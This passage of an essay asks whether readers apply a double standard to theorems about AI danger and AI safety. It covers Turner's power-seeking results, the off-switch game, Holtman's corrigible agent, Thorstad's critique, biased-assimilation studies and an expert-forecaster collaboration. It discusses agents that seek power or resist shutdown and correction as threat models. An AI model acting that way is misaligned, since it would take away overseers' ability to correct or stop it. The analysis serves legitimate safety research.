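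His reason was that the post treats a reward function as the trained agent's goal. In practice, reward is mostly a signal that the training process uses to adjust a neural network. The resulting network may pursue something else, and it won't be optimal.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, had made a similar objection in an earlier discussion. He pointed out that the best possible policy for a human would probably include being born with an enormous amount of knowledge, which tells us nothing about how humans behave. Turner compared his theorems to a physics exercise that treats a cow as a sphere, then adds whichever details matter. Ngo replied that some simplifications replace the subject with a different one. An optimal policy that lists the right move for every position is a cheat sheet, and it looks like skill only in very simple cases. Turner later wrote that Ngo had been "very right",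 and that not listening had been a serious error.

Turner's note calling his own work irrelevant can't have been easy to write, so it is good evidence that a proponent can apply a strict standard to his own side. Proofs of failure were scrutinised by others too, since researchers on the forum had already criticised the theorems, and one warned against citing the paper as formal proof of a core argument about AI risk.

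The objection in the note applies equally to proofs of safe behaviour, such as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot and Holtman's agent. A reader who accepts Turner's reason for discounting the power-seeking post should therefore discount those results too, at least as predictions about trained systems. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that have goals of their own and plan to achieve them.

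By September 2024, Turner had also become much less pessimistic about the technical side of alignment. His stricter view of the theorems may have contributed to this, or he may have become stricter because his outlook was already changing.

### Thorstad's footnote

Thorstad argues that failure theorems need "substantial additional assumptions" before they can support fears of catastrophe, and he examines those assumptions closely. One is Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that every goal that fits an agent's training is equally likely. To challenge this, Thorstad imagines finding someone's pet albino snake unattended. He has never been in this situation, but he would walk away because he has learned that stealing is wrong. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

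Thorstad examines the off-switch result much more briefly. He relies on it when he adds a shutdown request to Thornley's model, and calls it "one standard solution to the shutdown problem". A footnote cites Neth for objections, but the main text doesn't discuss what happens when the robot becomes confident enough to ignore a person who sometimes errs. Thorstad does consider machines that badly misunderstand what people want, but he leaves it to those who fear AI to show that such machines are likely.

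Thorstad's aim justifies most of this. He is examining the arguments for the claim that it is difficult to design a competent agent that will shut down on request when its actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe. He isn't trying to prove that AI will be safe, so he can use the off-switch game to show a gap in those arguments without showing that real machines will behave like the robot in the game.

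The argument for catastrophe requires many kinds of agent to seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad also writes that such a strong claim "should be given a correspondingly strong argument". That is reasonable, and he would presumably ask the same of someone who claimed that almost no agent would ever do this.

But finding a gap in an argument for danger doesn't show that AI is safe. Thorstad suggests that his results, together with other arguments, may make it less attractive to fund work on existential risk. How attractive that work is depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and finding a gap lowers that probability only as far as the argument had raised it. Anyone who uses the off-switch result to lower the estimate further is using it as evidence of safety, and in that case the objections in the footnote belong in the main text.

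### Are they judging the same claim?

In all three cases, part of the disagreement is about what the theorem is supposed to show. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem covers only the first of Soares and colleagues' four requirements, and only in situations where carrying on would be catastrophic. Turner wanted an agent that knows its own motives might be flawed and defers for that reason. The off-switch theorem achieves much of what Thorstad's version requires but little of what Turner wanted.

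The word "misaligned" is also ambiguous. Thorstad observes that a system which cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned under common definitions. It would be surprising if future systems had no flaws of that size. The argument for catastrophe requires much worse flaws, such as placing far too little value on people keeping control of their future. A theorem about imperfect goals can therefore seem decisive to someone who counts small flaws as misalignment and irrelevant to someone who counts only severe ones.

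Critics and proponents also have different machines in mind. Holtman was thinking of an AI in a factory, surrounded by barriers and overseers, while Turner was thinking of a system that might kill the people testing it. A proof with clearly stated conditions is useful engineering for the first machine. With the second, any of those conditions could fail, and a single failure might leave no chance to try again. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on how guests on the Lex Fridman podcast argue about AI risk, classifies both sides' premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. The dispute over Holtman's proof involved at least the first three kinds, so more mathematics alone wouldn't have settled it.

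The consequences of error explain another part of the difference. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that criticises the journal *Nature* for dismissing warnings about AI as fearmongering, argues that the bar for taking a claim seriously is "properly so low" when the possible harm is extreme. Thorstad, by contrast, thinks that the unprecedented level of international concern about AI needs an equally strong argument behind it. These positions are closer than they look because the essay addresses when to investigate a danger, while Thorstad mostly addresses when to believe in it. A failure theorem could easily merit investigation without being credible as a forecast.

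If a 1% chance of disaster is enough reason to study a proof of danger, a 1% chance of preventing the disaster is enough reason to study a proof of safety. Someone who cites the stakes to justify reading the first kind of paper, but dismisses the second kind based only on an abstract, applies this standard to only one side.

### Do people go easier on evidence they like?

The least flattering explanation is motivated reasoning. *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) tested it on 48 undergraduates who either supported or opposed capital punishment. Each student saw two purported studies of whether the death penalty deters crime, one supporting the student's view and one contradicting it. Both groups found the study that supported their view more convincing, including its methods, and the paper reports that the groups ended up further apart. This tendency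 to accept agreeable evidence at face value and look for flaws in the rest is called biased assimilation.

Later research supports the bias in judging evidence (biased assimilation) better than the growing divide in attitudes (polarisation). In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation on two controversial issues. They also found polarisation on capital punishment, generally stronger among people with extreme views, but this finding rests on people's own reports of how their attitudes had changed. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) distinguishes people who move from a moderate view to an extreme one from people who had no view and form a moderate one. Only the first group has polarised, and the study found this to be "a real but infrequent outcome" of seeing mixed evidence.

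It can also be reasonable to trust evidence more when it fits what one already believes. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a claim is true and thinks a new study has an 80% chance of being sound. A sound study always gets the right answer, and an unsound one is equally likely to be right or wrong. If the study supports the claim, the reader should now be about 88% sure that it is sound. If it contradicts the claim, that confidence should fall to about 44%, because the reader has good reason to suspect a mistake.

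The study that contradicts the claim should still lower the reader's belief in it from 90% to 50%, and two independent studies with opposite results should cancel out. The reader can reasonably rate the agreeable study more highly, but shouldn't become more confident after seeing one study on each side.

Readers can check a theorem's proof, so their prior beliefs mostly affect how plausible they find the bridging assumptions. Someone who already expects advanced AI to be dangerous will doubt that designers can give a machine a good prior over human wishes, and can reasonably discount the off-switch theorem for that reason. But they can't then cite the theorem's weakness as a further reason to expect danger, because that counts the same belief twice. Someone who doubts that trained systems pursue goals makes the same mistake if they discount the power-seeking theorems for that reason and then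 feel reassured by the weakness of the case for danger.

Yudkowsky's first reaction to Holtman's abstract fits both biased assimilation and a sensible suspicion of big claims in a field where few have held up. Holtman had a motive too, since he was defending his own work. Turner's reassessment is harder to explain as motivated reasoning because it went against work he was proud of.

### What happened when both sides argued for weeks?

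Hearing each other's best arguments may not be enough to bring the two sides together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-month tournament in which specialists debated threats to humanity with "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, yet neither changed the other's views much.

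The Forecasting Research Institute followed this with a smaller, eight-week project in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and asked them to work together to find the sources of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31.

| | Sceptics (median) | Worried group (median) |
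|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The medians moved slightly towards each other, so the groups didn't polarise as the students had. But the arguments may not have caused this. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

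The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. Their disagreement was also not mainly about the next few years. The participants looked for questions that events would answer by 2030 and that would change their minds, but one of the best was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The groups were much closer about the next thousand years than about this century, which suggests that much of the dispute was about how fast things will happen and how extreme the harm will be.

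The two groups still differed in general outlook. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that less intelligent species have often gone extinct when a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did when humans reached new continents. The worried group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps.

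How people judge theorems depends partly on how much they trust long theoretical arguments, whether or not the conclusions are reassuring. Someone who distrusts all such arguments will dismiss proofs of safety and proofs of failure alike as toy examples, and fall back on a general expectation that things will probably be fine. They can look biased against failure results when they are equally unpersuaded by safety results, which they needed less because they already expected things to go well.

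The project had only 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, so it can't show how common these outlooks are. It also didn't ask anyone to assess a theorem. Lasting disagreement is compatible with motivated reasoning on one side, both or neither. For both groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their peers would change their minds, which hints at social influence. The organisers thought it more likely that people were treating their peers' judgement as evidence than that they simply wanted to conform.

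### Reversing the conclusion

Readers can check for a double standard by asking whether they would accept the same proof if its conclusion were reversed. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argue in *Considering the opposite* that several biases come from people failing to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. In their two experiments, prompting people to consider the opposite corrected bias better than telling them to be fair.

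Applying the test to a theorem means keeping its model and assumptions and reversing only the result. Someone who rejects Holtman's proof because its model includes a clearly labelled button can imagine a proof, in the same model, that an agent will always try to stop people from pressing it. If they would happily cite that proof, the button wasn't their real objection. Someone who likes the off-switch result can imagine a paper proving that robots resist shutdown as long as people are perfectly rational, with doubts about rationality left to a footnote. If that would bother them, they should also object to the footnote in Thorstad's paper.

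The answers may still differ for a good reason. For example, a safety design has to work with a real button, but a failure theorem doesn't. The test is useful because it makes the reader state that reason.

To check for a double standard about existence proofs, it is better to reverse the conclusion people draw from the proof than the claim it proves. If one safe design wouldn't persuade a reader that AI will be safe by default, one unsafe design shouldn't persuade them that it will be dangerous by default. Reversing the claim itself is a poor test because the reverse of "some advanced agent accepts correction" is "some advanced agent resists correction", which hardly anyone doubts, so a reader who finds only the first one interesting isn't being unfair.
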